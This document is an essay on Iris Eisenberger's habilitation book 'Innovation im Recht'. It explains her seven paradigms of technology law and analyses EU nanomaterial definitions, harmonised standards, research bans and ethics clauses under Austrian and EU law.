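# Iris Eisenberger's "Innovation im Recht" and her theory of law and innovation

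## What the book asks and how it sorts the aims of technology law

*Innovation im Recht* ("Innovation in Law") is a book by the Austrian public lawyer Iris Eisenberger about how lawmakers regulate new technologies. It examines legal techniques such as bans, definitions and labelling duties, their effects, and when a legislature breaks constitutional or European Union law by using them. Eisenberger wrote it as her habilitation thesis, the second major thesis that qualifies a scholar for a professorship. The University of Vienna's page *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)* dates the habilitation to 2014. By then she had worked in the Constitutional Service of the Austrian Federal Chancellery and taken a master's degree in political theory in London. Since 2022 she has held a chair for innovation and public law in Vienna. The published book, Eisenberger (2016), is volume 176 of the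 series *Forschungen aus Staat und Recht* and has 351 numbered pages.

Eisenberger published several shorter pieces while developing the thesis. Universität Graz's *Verzeichnis der Publikationen* (2019) lists a series of dossiers on nanotechnology regulation that she co-wrote for the Austrian Academy of Sciences between 2010 and 2012. It also lists a 2012 newspaper article, written with Ch. J. Gruber, about machines that make social policy and who can hold the friendly voice in a car politically to account. The book addresses much the same problem in legal terms.

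The book has four parts: a six-page introduction, about 70 pages of sociological, historical and theoretical foundations, some 240 pages of legal analysis of the techniques, and a six-page conclusion. Verlag Österreich makes the introduction and table of contents freely available, but not the chapters. Readers without the printed volume can therefore read Eisenberger's aims, definitions and plan of argument in her own words, but only the headings of the detailed analysis.

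### Three inventions and two questions

Eisenberger opens with three products. Paro is a fluffy white robot shaped like a baby seal, about 50 centimetres long. A promotional video praises its healing effect on people with dementia, and the old people in it treat the robot as a living animal. RoboRoach is a real cockroach with a chip attached, which its owner steers by smartphone. It is meant to teach people about brains and nervous systems, and has been on sale to anyone for 99 dollars since 2014. BankVis is image-processing software for bank branches. It analyses people in the customer area in real time and treats body language, suspicious movements or particular physical features as signs of a coming robbery.

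She finds all three equally promising and disturbing. Paro could relieve nursing staff of some of their work, RoboRoach makes neuroscience experiments affordable, and BankVis might stop a crime before it happens. But they also raise questions about whether it is ethically defensible to give dementia patients a robot for company, whether people should be able to steer other living beings, and whether predictive crime-fighting is desirable at all. These are questions of value, so better engineering data would not settle them.

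Eisenberger draws two legal questions from this. The first, in constitutional law, is who has the authority to decide such value questions, and within what limits. The second, in administrative law, is what substantive, organisational and procedural rules the legislature has set for people who develop and use new technology.

Constitutional law determines who may make law, by what procedure, and which fundamental rights the lawmaker must respect. Administrative law governs how ministries, agencies and other public authorities act, including which products need a permit, which authority grants it and what the applicant must show. In Austria, Article 18 of the Federal Constitutional Law links the two fields especially tightly. It allows public authorities to act only on the basis of statutes, and the Constitutional Court has derived from it a requirement that parliament make statutes precise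 enough for a court to check an authority's decision against them. A statute that only required a minister to "regulate care robots appropriately" would very likely fail that test. European Union law also applies, taking precedence over national law and governing much of the market for products.

Inside these limits the legislature is free to make political choices. Eisenberger's term for that room is *rechtspolitischer Gestaltungsspielraum*, roughly legislative latitude, and she draws it wide. A legislature may act from irrational motives, or produce rules that work badly, and still remain within it. (The latitude does have an edge here, because the Constitutional Court also reads the principle of equality as forbidding rules without an objective justification.)

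### What counts as innovation, technology and steering

Eisenberger deliberately keeps her definitions minimal. Innovation means something new, as in ordinary speech. Technology is a collective term for "scientifically produced or especially complex techniques", a phrase she takes from a handbook on the ethics of technology edited by the philosopher Armin Grunwald. Steering (*Steuerung*) means legal intervention in the course of technological innovation. She uses it largely as a synonym for regulation, though she notes that "regulation" is more neutral because it does not usually imply an intended effect.

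Other scholars define innovation more narrowly. In the opening chapter of Eifert and Hoffmann-Riem (2009), *Innovationsverantwortung*, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and Saskia Fritzsche explain that the literature shaped by economics treats an innovation as a novelty of some significance that somebody wants to exploit commercially. That definition would exclude a prototype without a business plan, which Eisenberger counts as an innovation. Her broader definition suits her subject because much of the law she examines applies to research long before there is anything to sell.

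Eisenberger's definition of technology also avoids a difficulty with software. In *Einführung in das Technikrecht*, a textbook on technology law, the German lawyer Zech (2021) borrows from patent law and defines a technique as an instruction for action that uses natural causal laws. He concedes that computer programs don't fit this definition well, because some of them rest more on logical relations than on physical ones. BankVis is certainly complex, which is enough to make it technology under Eisenberger's definition.

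Eisenberger defines the legal side more narrowly, using "innovation law" to mean only technology-specific administrative law covering research, development, production and use. This excludes liability law, which Zech treats as a main instrument because the prospect of paying damages changes how manufacturers behave.

### The seven paradigms

Eisenberger sorts this body of law by what lawmakers typically want from it. She calls each typical aim a paradigm and names seven.

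Rationalisation aims to make production processes or products more uniform and efficient. Rules on the manufacture of machines and tools typically have this aim. Eisenberger's historical references include the German ironworks association, which standardised iron and steel products between 1860 and 1914 without waiting for the state.

Averting danger became more important with industrial mass production, because lawmakers wanted to protect life, health and similar legal interests. The Prussian steam-boiler laws of the nineteenth century are the standard example, and legal historians treat them as the origin of modern technical safety law.

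Precaution against risk came with nuclear power and genetic engineering. Zech explains how German law distinguishes risk from danger. A risk is the probability of some damage multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million euros is a risk of 1,000 euros. A danger, put simply, is a risk above a certain threshold, where damage of some weight is sufficiently probable in the foreseeable future. An authority needs a usable estimate to know that a risk has crossed the threshold, and with a new technology it often lacks one. If the probability in the example could be anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the risk is anywhere between one euro and 10,000 euros, and the classic law of danger gives the authority no clear ground to act. Precautionary law allows the authority to act despite this uncertainty. In Eisenberger's account, such law also serves to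 acquire the missing knowledge and to weigh opposed interests, in order to prevent conflicts or keep them orderly.

Under the paradigm of promoting innovation, lawmakers try to advance new technology. Eisenberger's material here includes EU definitions of nanomaterials, statutory goals, and the technical standards of product law.

Ethicisation responds to normative uncertainty, in which people no longer know which rules ought to hold. Research on chimeras, which combine cells of different species, and on enhancing human abilities creates this uncertainty by blurring the lines between human, animal, nature and machine. Lawmakers then use law to give orientation, for example through a ban or a clause that requires ethical acceptability. Zech argues that moral objections from outside the law should in principle not enter it through general clauses. Eisenberger takes a descriptive approach. She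 observes that legislatures do write ethics into technology law and asks what follows legally.

Socio-economisation makes research or marketing depend on how it affects society and the economy. A clear example would be a clause that let an authority refuse a product because it would burden a social group. Eisenberger also includes technology clauses in this category. These are provisions that refer to an external technical standard, such as the state of the art.

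The last paradigm is democratisation. Eisenberger writes that complex systems such as the internet de-individualise society, and lawmakers respond by involving individuals in decisions about a technology's future and giving them powers to help shape it. Her main example is the duty to label products that contain nanomaterials.

Eisenberger gives only the last four a full legal analysis. She leaves out rationalisation, danger and precaution because lawyers have already written so much about them, and she points to standard works from 1979, 1990 and 1994. This division is sensible, but the categories overlap. The 1979 work, by Peter Marburger, is about the rules of technology in law, and Zech discusses technology clauses as a device of safety law. Eisenberger examines the same clauses under socio-economisation. So a legal technique does not inherently belong to one paradigm, and her third chapter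 covers part of the old safety law after all.

The chapter headings also name the effect each paradigm is supposed to have. Ethicisation is meant to reduce fear, democratisation to raise acceptance, and socio-economisation to build value, though this last heading ends in a question mark. Promotion and ethicisation together take up about three quarters of the analysis, while socio-economisation gets only 26 pages.

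### Sorting Paro

Eisenberger opens the book with Paro, a robot seal, but does not sort it under the seven headings in the introduction. Sorting it is a fair test of the scheme, because a legislature could write rules for the seal under each heading. Common specifications for its parts would rationalise production. A duty to test the battery for fire and the fur for germs would avert danger. If nobody knows what years of contact with such a robot do to a person with dementia, a duty to follow patients over time would be precaution. A grant for nursing homes that buy one would promote innovation. An ethics committee might have to decide whether staff may let a patient go on believing that the seal is alive. Another rule might forbid homes to cut nursing posts when they acquire one. Residents and their relatives could also get a say in whether their home uses it.

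The paradigms therefore sort legal provisions, not technologies, by purpose. Even a single provision can be hard to sort, because it may serve more than one purpose. A label that lists the robot's sensors, for example, warns the buyer of a hazard and also helps the buyer judge the product as a citizen. The aims may also conflict, as when a ministry subsidises work that an ethics committee is delaying, and the scheme does not rank them.

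Some overlap does little harm in a descriptive scheme. It matters more when someone challenges a rule in court, because the justification a legislature must offer depends on the aim it claims. A legislature that bans Paro to protect health needs evidence of harm to health. If it bans Paro because deceiving dementia patients offends their dignity, medical data are largely irrelevant and the dispute is about the value itself. A legislature with mixed motives has some reason to claim whichever aim is easiest to defend.

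### Whether law can steer technology

The book's main argument starts from the premise that legislatures regulate technological innovation and usually want to achieve something by doing so. This sounds trivial, but Austrian legal scholarship has traditionally been sceptical of it. Eisenberger cites a 1993 article by the lawyer Pauger on environmental impact assessment as an example of a widespread view that technological innovation follows its own laws and that legal rules cannot steer it.

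She draws her reply from the history of technology law. Lawmakers have long regulated machines, factories, reactors and genes, and have had recognisable aims that changed along with the technologies. The first section of her foundations chapter is titled "Myths of innovation steering".

This history shows that legislatures try to influence technology, but not whether they succeed. A determinist could accept every historical example and answer that the technology would have developed in much the same way regardless. Outright prohibitions are better evidence against the strong form of determinism. One purpose of the German Atomic Energy Act, which Zech cites, is to end commercial electricity generation from nuclear power in an orderly way, and a state that closes an industry by statute has influenced the use of a technology.

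However, the use of a technology is easier to regulate than the earlier stages. Zech separates the development, dissemination and application of a technology, and a legal rule may be effective at one stage and have hardly any effect at another. In Eifert and Hoffmann-Riem, Hoffmann-Riem and Fritzsche describe the early phases, from invention to market readiness, as discontinuous, fragmented and full of loops, and they conclude that classic commands and prohibitions can capture such processes only to a very limited extent. Scepticism of Pauger's kind is more plausible for these phases than for products already on the market.

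Part of the dispute is also resolved once it is clear that a statute acts on people, influencing how they deal with a technology, and cannot instruct the technology itself. Zech accepts that technology has a certain autonomy, in that engineers write their own rules in standards bodies and the subject has become too complex for lawyers to master alone. But that autonomy lies with organised people, and lawmakers can cooperate with them or constrain them. The historian Monika Dommann (2005) also takes a middle position, distancing herself from both technological determinism and what she calls a faith in law. She looks instead at how legal systems fit new things into old traditions. Eisenberger does not believe in unlimited steering either, and her section on its limits is nearly as long as the one on the paradigms.

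### How techniques move the power to decide

The next premise is that lawmakers use recurring techniques in a targeted and systematic way. These range from ordinary rules of conduct, through clauses on acceptability and compatibility, to principles written into administrative law. Some originated in technology law, while others are familiar devices used in unfamiliar roles. Eisenberger does not claim that her inventory is complete. An incomplete inventory is enough to show that a technique recurs, but it is weaker evidence that legislatures choose the technique on purpose, since drafters also copy one another out of habit. This part of the argument depends on how closely the individual provisions resemble each other in function.

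The techniques are of constitutional interest because, according to the third premise, they shift decision-making power and interpretive authority within the legal system. When a statute requires a machine to meet the state of the art, parliament has decided that the machine must be safe, but engineers largely decide how safe, often on an unelected standards committee. When a rule admits only ethically acceptable research, whoever interprets "acceptable" decides what is admitted, whether that is an ethics committee, a funding agency or a university. Eisenberger refers to the Austrian public lawyer Gabriele Kucsko-Stadlmayer, who described in 2002 how the state was increasingly handing responsibility to forces in society.

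Constitutional and EU law limit such shifts, though nothing in Eisenberger's introduction suggests that the shifts are unlawful as such. A legislature may use each technique under certain conditions and only up to a certain point, which Eisenberger tries to locate in the long third part. The headings there include limits on transferring powers to the administration, deficits in the rule of law, and problems of democracy and the separation of powers. Article 18 is the clearest case, because if parliament must determine in the statute what an authority may do, it cannot meet that duty by referring to a standard that others write and revise without it.

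Eisenberger is particularly interested in cases where lawmakers justify regulating a technology, or leaving it alone, with arguments from the technology itself, such as that it moves too fast for legislation or that only specialists understand it. Such facts can be legally relevant. If no laboratory can reliably measure a property, a duty to measure it may be disproportionate. But these facts bear on what a sensible rule would contain, while the constitution already determines who may make the rule and within which limits. A legislature that cites the nature of the technology is still making a political choice and is still accountable for it under the same law. Someone who believes that technology dictates its own course will not accept this, which is why the historical reply to Pauger in the dispute over steering has to come first.

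### The method, and Hoffmann-Riem's larger programme

Eisenberger describes which techniques occur, what they have in common, how they differ and how they spread, and then puts them in order. She says expressly that she is not looking for the "right" or "optimal" technique. Her analysis is partly functional, examining what a provision does, and partly doctrinal in the classic sense, interpreting the provision in the light of administrative, constitutional and EU law. She places the work within general administrative law, which covers the structures common to special fields such as chemicals law or hospital law.

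The obvious comparison for Eisenberger's book is the research programme on innovation and law that Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a German public lawyer and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, built up over many years. The programme's range is much wider. Hoffmann-Riem's 885-page *Innovation und Recht* (2016), published in the same year as Eisenberger's book, deals with social as well as technological innovation and covers labour and health systems, digital communication and constitutional law as well as gene technology and nanotechnology. According to the bookseller's description, it uses innovation as a reference field for examining what society now requires of law and legal method, with help from research on knowledge and innovation. Other volumes in the programme include contributions from other disciplines. *Innovationsfördernde Regulierung* (2012), for example, has 15 contributions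 from law, economics and research on science, companies and technology, according to a review in *Der Staat*.

The programme also has a stated goal, which Hoffmann-Riem and Fritzsche call innovation responsibility. This means taking care that innovations are compatible with the common good, and it applies to private innovators as well as the state. Eisenberger sets no comparable goal in her introduction. She sets aside the general debate on the steering function of law, including the school of administrative law that Hoffmann-Riem helped to found, because she considers it already well covered.

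Eisenberger is close to Hoffmann-Riem and Fritzsche on one point, their distinction between innovations outside the law and innovations in the law, such as a new legal instrument or a novel reading of an old norm. Her title means "Innovation in law", and the techniques she discusses are largely legal innovations that legislatures produced because they had to deal with innovations outside the law. She told the University of Vienna that she works on "both the law of innovation and innovation in law".

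The results of Eisenberger's narrower method are open to legal challenge, which is an advantage. A court can decide whether a certain clause satisfies Article 18, and another lawyer can show where the reasoning fails. It is much harder to establish whether innovators as a group act responsibly. But Eisenberger runs into difficulty when she goes beyond description. She promises to show that the techniques are effective, and to report in her conclusion whether they achieve their purposes and what side effects they have. She defends this with the administrative lawyer Franz Merli's argument that measuring a law against its own goals requires little more than lawyers already do when they interpret a statute by its purpose or test whether a measure is proportionate. This is convincing for identifying goals and matching means to them, but less so for measuring effects in the world. Finding out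 whether a label on a sunscreen with nanoparticles makes buyers more accepting of nanotechnology requires evidence from buyers, while a court that reviews proportionality will often settle for a plausible assumption.

Critics may well have challenged her on this. Open searches turn up no review of the book, but law journals keep many of their reviews behind subscriptions.

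## Legal definitions, statutory goals and technical standards that promote innovation

Eisenberger begins her legal analysis with rules meant to help new technology. Her chapter "Promoting innovation through regulation" covers three techniques. Lawmakers can define a new technology, name innovation as a goal in a statute, or leave technical details to standards that manufacturers may follow or ignore. She calls the last technique *Normen als Angebot*, or norms as an offer. These techniques don't provide funding, but they can help innovators by making it easier to predict how the law will treat a new product. Each leaves part of the decision about how to treat the product to someone other than parliament.

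### What the EU counts as a nanomaterial

Particles smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and EU lawmakers have written special testing and labelling duties for them. Companies need a definition to know whether these duties apply to them. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) provides a general one. Under it, a material is a nanomaterial if it contains particles, loose or clumped together, and at least 50% of them by number measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more external dimensions. The definition covers both natural and manufactured particles, whether or not they are hazardous.

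The definition is based on the number of particles rather than their mass, which greatly affects which materials qualify. A powder of 100 solid spheres of equal density, 60 of them 50 nanometres across and 40 of them 500 nanometres across, is a nanomaterial because 60% of its particles are in the size range. But the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs as much as 1,000 small ones, and the small spheres make up only 60/40,060 of the total mass, or about 0.15%. With a 50% threshold by mass, the same powder would fall far short. The Commission's scientific committee recommended counting because a tiny share of the mass can contain most of the particles.

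The two limits in the definition are partly political. The committee found no scientific evidence for the commonly used upper limit of 100 nanometres. The scientific advice was to set the threshold for the share of small particles at 0.15% by number (the match with the mass figure above is a coincidence). The Commission raised this to 50% because so many materials would otherwise have qualified. It also allowed lawmakers to set a threshold as low as 1% in specific cases where concerns for the environment, health, safety or competitiveness justify it.

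The European Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014, but the review lasted until 2021. The *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) keeps the size range. It also keeps the 50% threshold, as shown by the operative sentence quoted in the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EC Revises Definition of Nanomaterials*. A nanomaterial must now "consist of" solid particles, where before it only had to contain particles. This excludes droplets in sprays and emulsions, and large solid products that only have a nanoscale structure on their surface.

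The French health and safety agency ANSES called the new version too restrictive and warned that it could weaken the protection of health and the environment. The German occupational safety institute BAuA (2019) had already said it saw no need to define and regulate nanomaterials as a single group in worker-protection law. The definition classifies materials by size, regardless of hazard, which helps explain both objections.

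### Who may change the definition

The Commission can adopt a recommendation on its own, but the recommendation has legal force only when binding law incorporates it, as the EU chemicals regulation REACH did with the 2011 text. When the Commission revised its definition, REACH did not change automatically. In June 2025, REACH and several other laws still used the 2011 version, according to the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025).

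The EU regulations on cosmetics and novel foods contain their own binding definitions, and both authorise the Commission to adapt them to technical progress. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits this power. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, Parliament and the Council, may delegate only non-essential elements of a law. In 2005, ruling on the United Kingdom's challenge to a regulation on smoke flavourings, the Court of Justice accepted that lawmakers may leave details to the Commission if they settle the essential elements themselves.

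It is debatable whether a definition is essential. Changing a size limit because instruments have improved can decide which companies have to test and label their products, so the change is more than a technical detail. The Commission's rewrite of the nanomaterial definition for food labels in December 2013 led to a political dispute. The European Parliament vetoed it in March 2014, objecting that it would exempt additives already on the market from the nano label. In Austria, Article 18 of the Federal Constitutional Law sets a comparable limit for a minister who fills in a definition by ordinance.

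Eisenberger returned to the binding EU definitions in a 2019 article for *Nature Nanotechnology*, written with M. Miernicki and three scientists, T. Hofmann, F. von der Kammer and A. Praetorius. She and Miernicki analysed the legal wording, and Miernicki and the scientists assessed whether anyone could apply it in practice. They found terms without a clear meaning, such as "insoluble" and "characteristic properties", and definitions without a threshold. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether a single 50-nanometre sphere among a hundred is enough for a material to meet the definition. Because of measurement problems, the group considered it nearly impossible in practice to classify materials as the regulations require. They warned that the rules might fail to protect health and the environment and leave developers in legal uncertainty.

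This fits poorly with Eisenberger's classification of the technique as one that promotes innovation. The article's strongest arguments concern wording and measurement. One can plausibly infer from them that innovation suffers, but the group presents this only as a possibility.

Rauscher, Kestens and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance on the implementation of the Commission Recommendation 2022/C 229/01*, explain how to apply the revised definition, and the Joint Research Centre has produced certified samples of titanium dioxide and barium sulfate to make laboratory testing more reliable. However, better instruments will not determine what "insoluble" means in the cosmetics regulation.

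### Innovation as a statutory goal

The second technique is to name innovation as one of a statute's aims, usually near the start of the text. An EU example is Article 1 of REACH, under which the regulation aims to ensure a high level of protection for health and the environment and the free circulation of substances, "while enhancing competitiveness and innovation".

Suppose a company has invented a coating but lacks the safety data that REACH requires for registration. It cannot rely on the innovation goal in Article 1 to sell the coating, because Article 5 bars substances from the market if the company has not registered them as required. The goal becomes relevant where the detailed rules leave a choice. If two readings of an unclear provision protect health equally well, the goal is a reason to prefer the one that obstructs new products less. Protection still carries more weight, since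 the Court of Justice treated it as REACH's main purpose in a 2009 case about registration duties. Article 9 helps an inventor more than the goal does, because it sets out conditions and a legal consequence that a company can rely on in court. It exempts substances used in product and process research from registration for five years.

Austria's Universities Act contains a close parallel, which the Austrian public lawyer Magdalena Pöschl cites in *Private Rechtsetzung in der Wissenschaft* (2018). Section 3 gives universities the task of supporting the practical use of their research results. The provision does not use the word "innovation", but its aim is much the same. A rectorate that refused on principle to deal with patents or companies would be neglecting one of its statutory tasks. But a researcher could hardly sue for a spin-off company under section 3, and the university could not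 use it to forbid basic research with no foreseeable application, because the constitution protects academic freedom.

Goals therefore give power mainly to the authorities and courts that weigh them against one another, especially when a statute lists several without ranking them. Article 18 limits this too, since a bare instruction to promote innovation would be too vague to justify restricting anyone's rights. Austrian courts are less strict in spatial planning, where they accept statutes that consist largely of goals if detailed procedural rules make up for the missing content. A legislature that wanted to steer a technology mainly by goals would probably need similar procedural rules.

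### How norms as an offer work

The third technique, used mostly in EU product law, leaves much more of the decision to private parties. An example is assessing whether a cowboy carnival costume catches fire easily. Merli uses this as the first example in *Bewertung durch Private*, a chapter about private parties that assess people and products for the state. He takes it from Eisenberger's chapter in the same 2015 volume, "Regelbildung durch Private" ("Rule-making by private parties").

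EU lawmakers first set an essential requirement in very general terms. For example, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 says that a toy must not be a dangerous flammable element in the child's environment, which gives manufacturers little guidance. The Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to work out the detail. For toys, CEN has a flammability standard that describes the test and limits how fast a flame may spread over the fabric. *Standardisierung von KI und IoT* (Ebers 2022) outlines this standardisation process for products including AI systems.

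The Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, if a costume meets the standard, authorities must presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" is rebuttable, so an authority can still take the costume off the market if the costume proves dangerous.

The Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO, 2025) defines certification as a neutral third party's confirmation that a product, service, system or person meets the requirements of a standard. It defines accreditation as a national accreditation body's confirmation that the assessor is competent. Merli explains that manufacturers must have all but fairly harmless products assessed by an independent body, usually a private company, before they may sell them.

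Standards are recommendations, and lawmakers make only a few of them binding, as the Austrian Standards Institute's *Normung in Österreich* (2017) emphasises. But under the toy directive, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards for every relevant risk may check its own production, while one that does not must have an independent body examine the design, which is expensive. The Swiss association Electrosuisse's *Normung und Recht* (2019) acknowledges that standards carry considerable weight in practice, because many manufacturers want the presumption of conformity and because standards also serve as a reference for the state of the art.

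### The case for standards, and the objections

Standards bodies have expertise that ministries lack. According to the Bundeskanzleramt's *Österreichische Normungsstrategie*, the Austrian government's strategy paper, standards contain the collective expertise of the people who help develop them. Private rules also spread across borders more easily than state law. Pöschl shows this with the rules that researchers have set for themselves, which cross borders between states, between the Austrian federation and its provinces, and between institutions. Agreeing on such rules takes time, but she doubts that governments would have agreed any faster.

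Flexibility is harder to preserve once a statute refers to a private text. Pöschl's example is the Austrian Medical Devices Act, which made the 2008 version of an international doctors' declaration binding, even after a newer version existed. She suspects that the legislature specified a fixed version to avoid being accused of unconstitutionally delegating its power to a private association. Norms as an offer seem to avoid this dilemma. The list of standards can change without a new statute, and because manufacturers may ignore the standards, nobody has formally transferred any power to make law. But this defence depends on manufacturers being free to refuse, and the toy directive makes refusing costly.

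Eisenberger's list of legal problems begins with the rule of law, which requires that people can read the rules that apply to them and have a court review them. Standards bodies, however, sell their texts and claim copyright in them. The Court of Justice has brought standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone under an Irish youth centre, it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it may interpret them. In 2022 it ruled in a Dutch case on cigarette emissions, where the EU tobacco directive referred to measuring methods of the International Organization for Standardization that the Official Journal had never published. The Court held that these methods could bind tobacco companies, which had access to them, but not the general public. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to four harmonised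 standards, three on toy safety and one on testing coated items for the release of nickel, and annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose them. That judgment concerned access to documents held by the Commission, and it did not abolish copyright in standards or oblige standards bodies to give away everything they publish.

Getting a court to review a standard's content is more difficult, because a private association writes the standard and a claimant usually has to challenge something the Commission did with it. Even governments struggle to do this. Germany considered several construction standards incomplete, and in 2020 it lost its final appeals over the Commission's refusal to act as it wished. National certification can be easier to challenge. In *Fra.bo* (2012), a case about copper pipe fittings, the Court applied the rules on free movement of goods directly to DVGW, the German gas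 and water association, because German law treated products with its certificate as compliant and products without it could hardly reach the market.

The democratic objection to technical standards is that the people who write them are not the people who have to live with them. In the University of Graz's *Speaking of standards*, Staudegger notes that industry is heavily over-represented on some committees, and that outsiders must still follow rules they did not help to shape. DVGW, which has an obvious interest in the matter, replies that committees close to the state are less transparent than private ones and almost entirely lack a public objection procedure. Pöschl suggests judging such disputes by whom the rules affect. A profession may settle what concerns only its own members, but its expertise does not entitle it to decide for everybody else. By this test, engineers can agree among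 themselves on the format of a technical drawing, but not on how quickly a child's costume may burn. That rule affects the public, and a public objection procedure does not replace a decision by someone whom voters can remove.

Harmonised standards weaken the separation of powers by blurring institutional roles. The Commission, an executive body, orders the standard and decides whether to list it, private committees write what is effectively a general rule, and private companies apply it. Merli (2018), in *Staatliche Aufgaben, private Akteure*, cites Eisenberger's 2015 chapter on how difficult it is to secure public accountability and control when private parties share in the state's work. Her examples there include harmonised standards and network codes, the technical rules for energy grids. If a certified costume burns a child, the legislature can say that it required safety, the committee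 can say that it only offered a standard, and the certifier can say that it applied the agreed test.

Eisenberger spends about nine pages on these legal problems and less than one on whether norms as an offer promote innovation. Whether they do probably depends on how new the product is. A company that sews costumes from ordinary polyester knows what to test and can do the testing in-house. If a competitor develops a fibre that the standard's test does not suit, it has to pay for an outside examination until a committee that may well include polyester manufacturers revises the standard.

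## Bans, ethics clauses, social tests and public involvement

The techniques in Eisenberger's first chapter mostly help innovators. Those in her other three chapters can stop a project, attach conditions to it or change what the public thinks of it. The second chapter, "Angstabbau durch Ethisierung" (reducing fear through ethicisation), treats moral rules as a remedy for public unease. Even a ban can help innovation, because people may find other genetic research easier to accept if parliament forbids human cloning. The third chapter is titled "Wertaufbau durch Sozio-Ökonomisierung?" (building value through socio-economisation). "Wert" can mean economic or moral value, and the question mark leaves open whether tests of social and economic effects build either. The last chapter is titled "Akzeptanzsteigerung durch Demokratisierung" (raising acceptance through democratisation). Lawmakers who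 involve citizens in order to raise acceptance have already assumed that the technology will go ahead.

### Bans on funding, research and exploitation

Eisenberger separates EU funding bans, national bans on innovation and bans on commercial exploitation. The law on human embryos contains an example of each.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, does not fund projects that aim at reproductive cloning, heritable changes to human genes or the creation of embryos solely for research. These exclusions, which its predecessor also had, do not make the research illegal. Belgium, for example, lets scientists create embryos for research under certain conditions, and a Belgian laboratory can do so with Belgian money.

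Section 9 of Austria's Reproductive Medicine Act goes further and forbids using fertilised eggs, or cells that develop from them, for anything except medically assisted reproduction, regardless of who funds the work.

The EU's 1998 directive on biotechnological inventions restricts exploitation by ruling out patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. In *Brüstle* (2011), a case that Greenpeace brought against a German neuroscientist's patent, the Court of Justice extended the exclusion to inventions that require the prior destruction of embryos. This is a weak ban, because an inventor without a patent may still sell the product and competitors may copy it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is stricter and prohibits making the human body and its parts, as such, a source of financial gain.

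Freedom of research limits what lawmakers can forbid. Article 17 of Austria's Basic Law of 1867, which Pöschl discusses in *Freedom of Research in Austria* (2022), declares research and its teaching free. Eisenberger and Michael Nentwich summarise the case law in *Der EU-Verhaltenskodex zur Nano-F&E*, a 2012 dossier for the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna. Article 17 has no clause allowing parliament to restrict this freedom, but scientists must still obey general laws such as the criminal code. The Constitutional Court objects to rules that single out science in order to narrow its freedom. The two kinds of rule can be hard to tell apart. Section 9 looks like a general protection because it forbids every use of an embryo except reproduction, but research is the main other use that anyone has in mind.

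Where the constitution leaves room to justify a restriction, courts test whether it is proportionate. The restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, go no further than necessary and impose no excessive burden. As with a ban on Paro, the result depends largely on how lawmakers describe the aim. Suppose a couple has finished fertility treatment and the clinic will discard the remaining embryos. A research ban would not save them, so it looks unsuitable for preserving embryonic life, but it would fully achieve the aim of stopping people from using embryos as raw material.

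In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Austria's ban on egg donation and on donated sperm for in vitro fertilisation. It held that moral concerns and social acceptability were not enough on their own to justify a complete ban on a reproductive technique. But it upheld the Austrian rules, because it gave states wide discretion on a question that divided Europe. Austria's parliament legalised egg donation in 2015. The judgment supports Eisenberger's view that legislatures have broad latitude, but a government that bans a technique to reduce public fear still needs a second reason.

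Funding bans are easier to defend. In *Erste Stellungnahme zu der „Empfehlung der Kommission für einen Verhaltenskodex“* (2008), the lawyers Vöneky and von Achenbach found no general right to research money in EU law. They added that some German constitutional lawyers see a problem when the state replaces researchers' basic funding with grants for topics it chooses. They also considered the EU's guarantee of research freedom, Article 13 of the Charter, too weakly developed to establish a breach. That guarantee has since become stronger. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied it against Hungary over a law that had pushed the Central European University to leave Budapest.

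### Ethics clauses and the nanotechnology code

Lawmakers decide what is forbidden when they pass a ban, but an ethics clause leaves that decision to whoever applies it. Eisenberger's main openly available study of this problem is a 2012 working paper, *EU-Verhaltenskodex Nanotechnologie*, on the EU's code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Her dossier with Nentwich draws on it, partly word for word.

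The European Commission adopted its *Code of Conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* in February 2008 as an annex to a recommendation. It was the EU's first legal act specifically on nanotechnology. The Commission had hoped for an international instrument but found no support for one. The code addresses member states, employers, funders, researchers and any citizen or group with an interest in the field. Its seven principles range from the common good and precaution to innovation and accountability. Some of its guidelines are more specific. Funders should not support work that might violate fundamental rights or basic ethical principles, such as the development of artificial viruses that could cause disease. Nobody should do research whose only purpose is to enhance human abilities artificially. Manufacturers should keep nano-objects out of food and the human body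 as long as the long-term risks remain unknown.

Like the Commission's definition of nanomaterial, the code can gain legal force when a binding text refers to it. Eisenberger and Nentwich describe several ways this could happen. In the Netherlands, the law required the national research funding body to include the code in its grant contracts. A Dutch physicist who signed such a contract was contractually bound to follow the code, and the funder could presumably demand its money back after a breach.

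University rules could have a similar effect. Eisenberger and Nentwich knew of no Austrian university that referred to the code, but several had set up ethics committees to assess research by unspecified ethical principles, and these could have used the code as a guide. At the University of Salzburg, such a review could end with a ban on the project. The University of Vienna now has a binding code of conduct that requires researchers to consult its ethics committee on the kinds of project listed in the university's statute. A reference to the code in a performance agreement, the contract between a university and the science ministry, would have a weaker effect. It would bind both parties, but legal scholars do not think it would bind individual researchers.

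Vöneky and von Achenbach argue that the code has considerable force even without any of this. The Commission presented it as the measure of responsible research, so critics can call any departure from it unethical, and the Commission also planned to monitor compliance. Vöneky and von Achenbach doubt that the Commission had the power to issue a recommendation with such strong practical effects. Eisenberger answered this objection in a 2010 working paper, arguing that recommendations are meant to have practical influence and that the treaties provide them for fields where the EU lacks the power to make binding rules. This is a good answer on the question of power, but it does little for an applicant who loses a grant because a reviewer considers the project unethical under an officially voluntary text.

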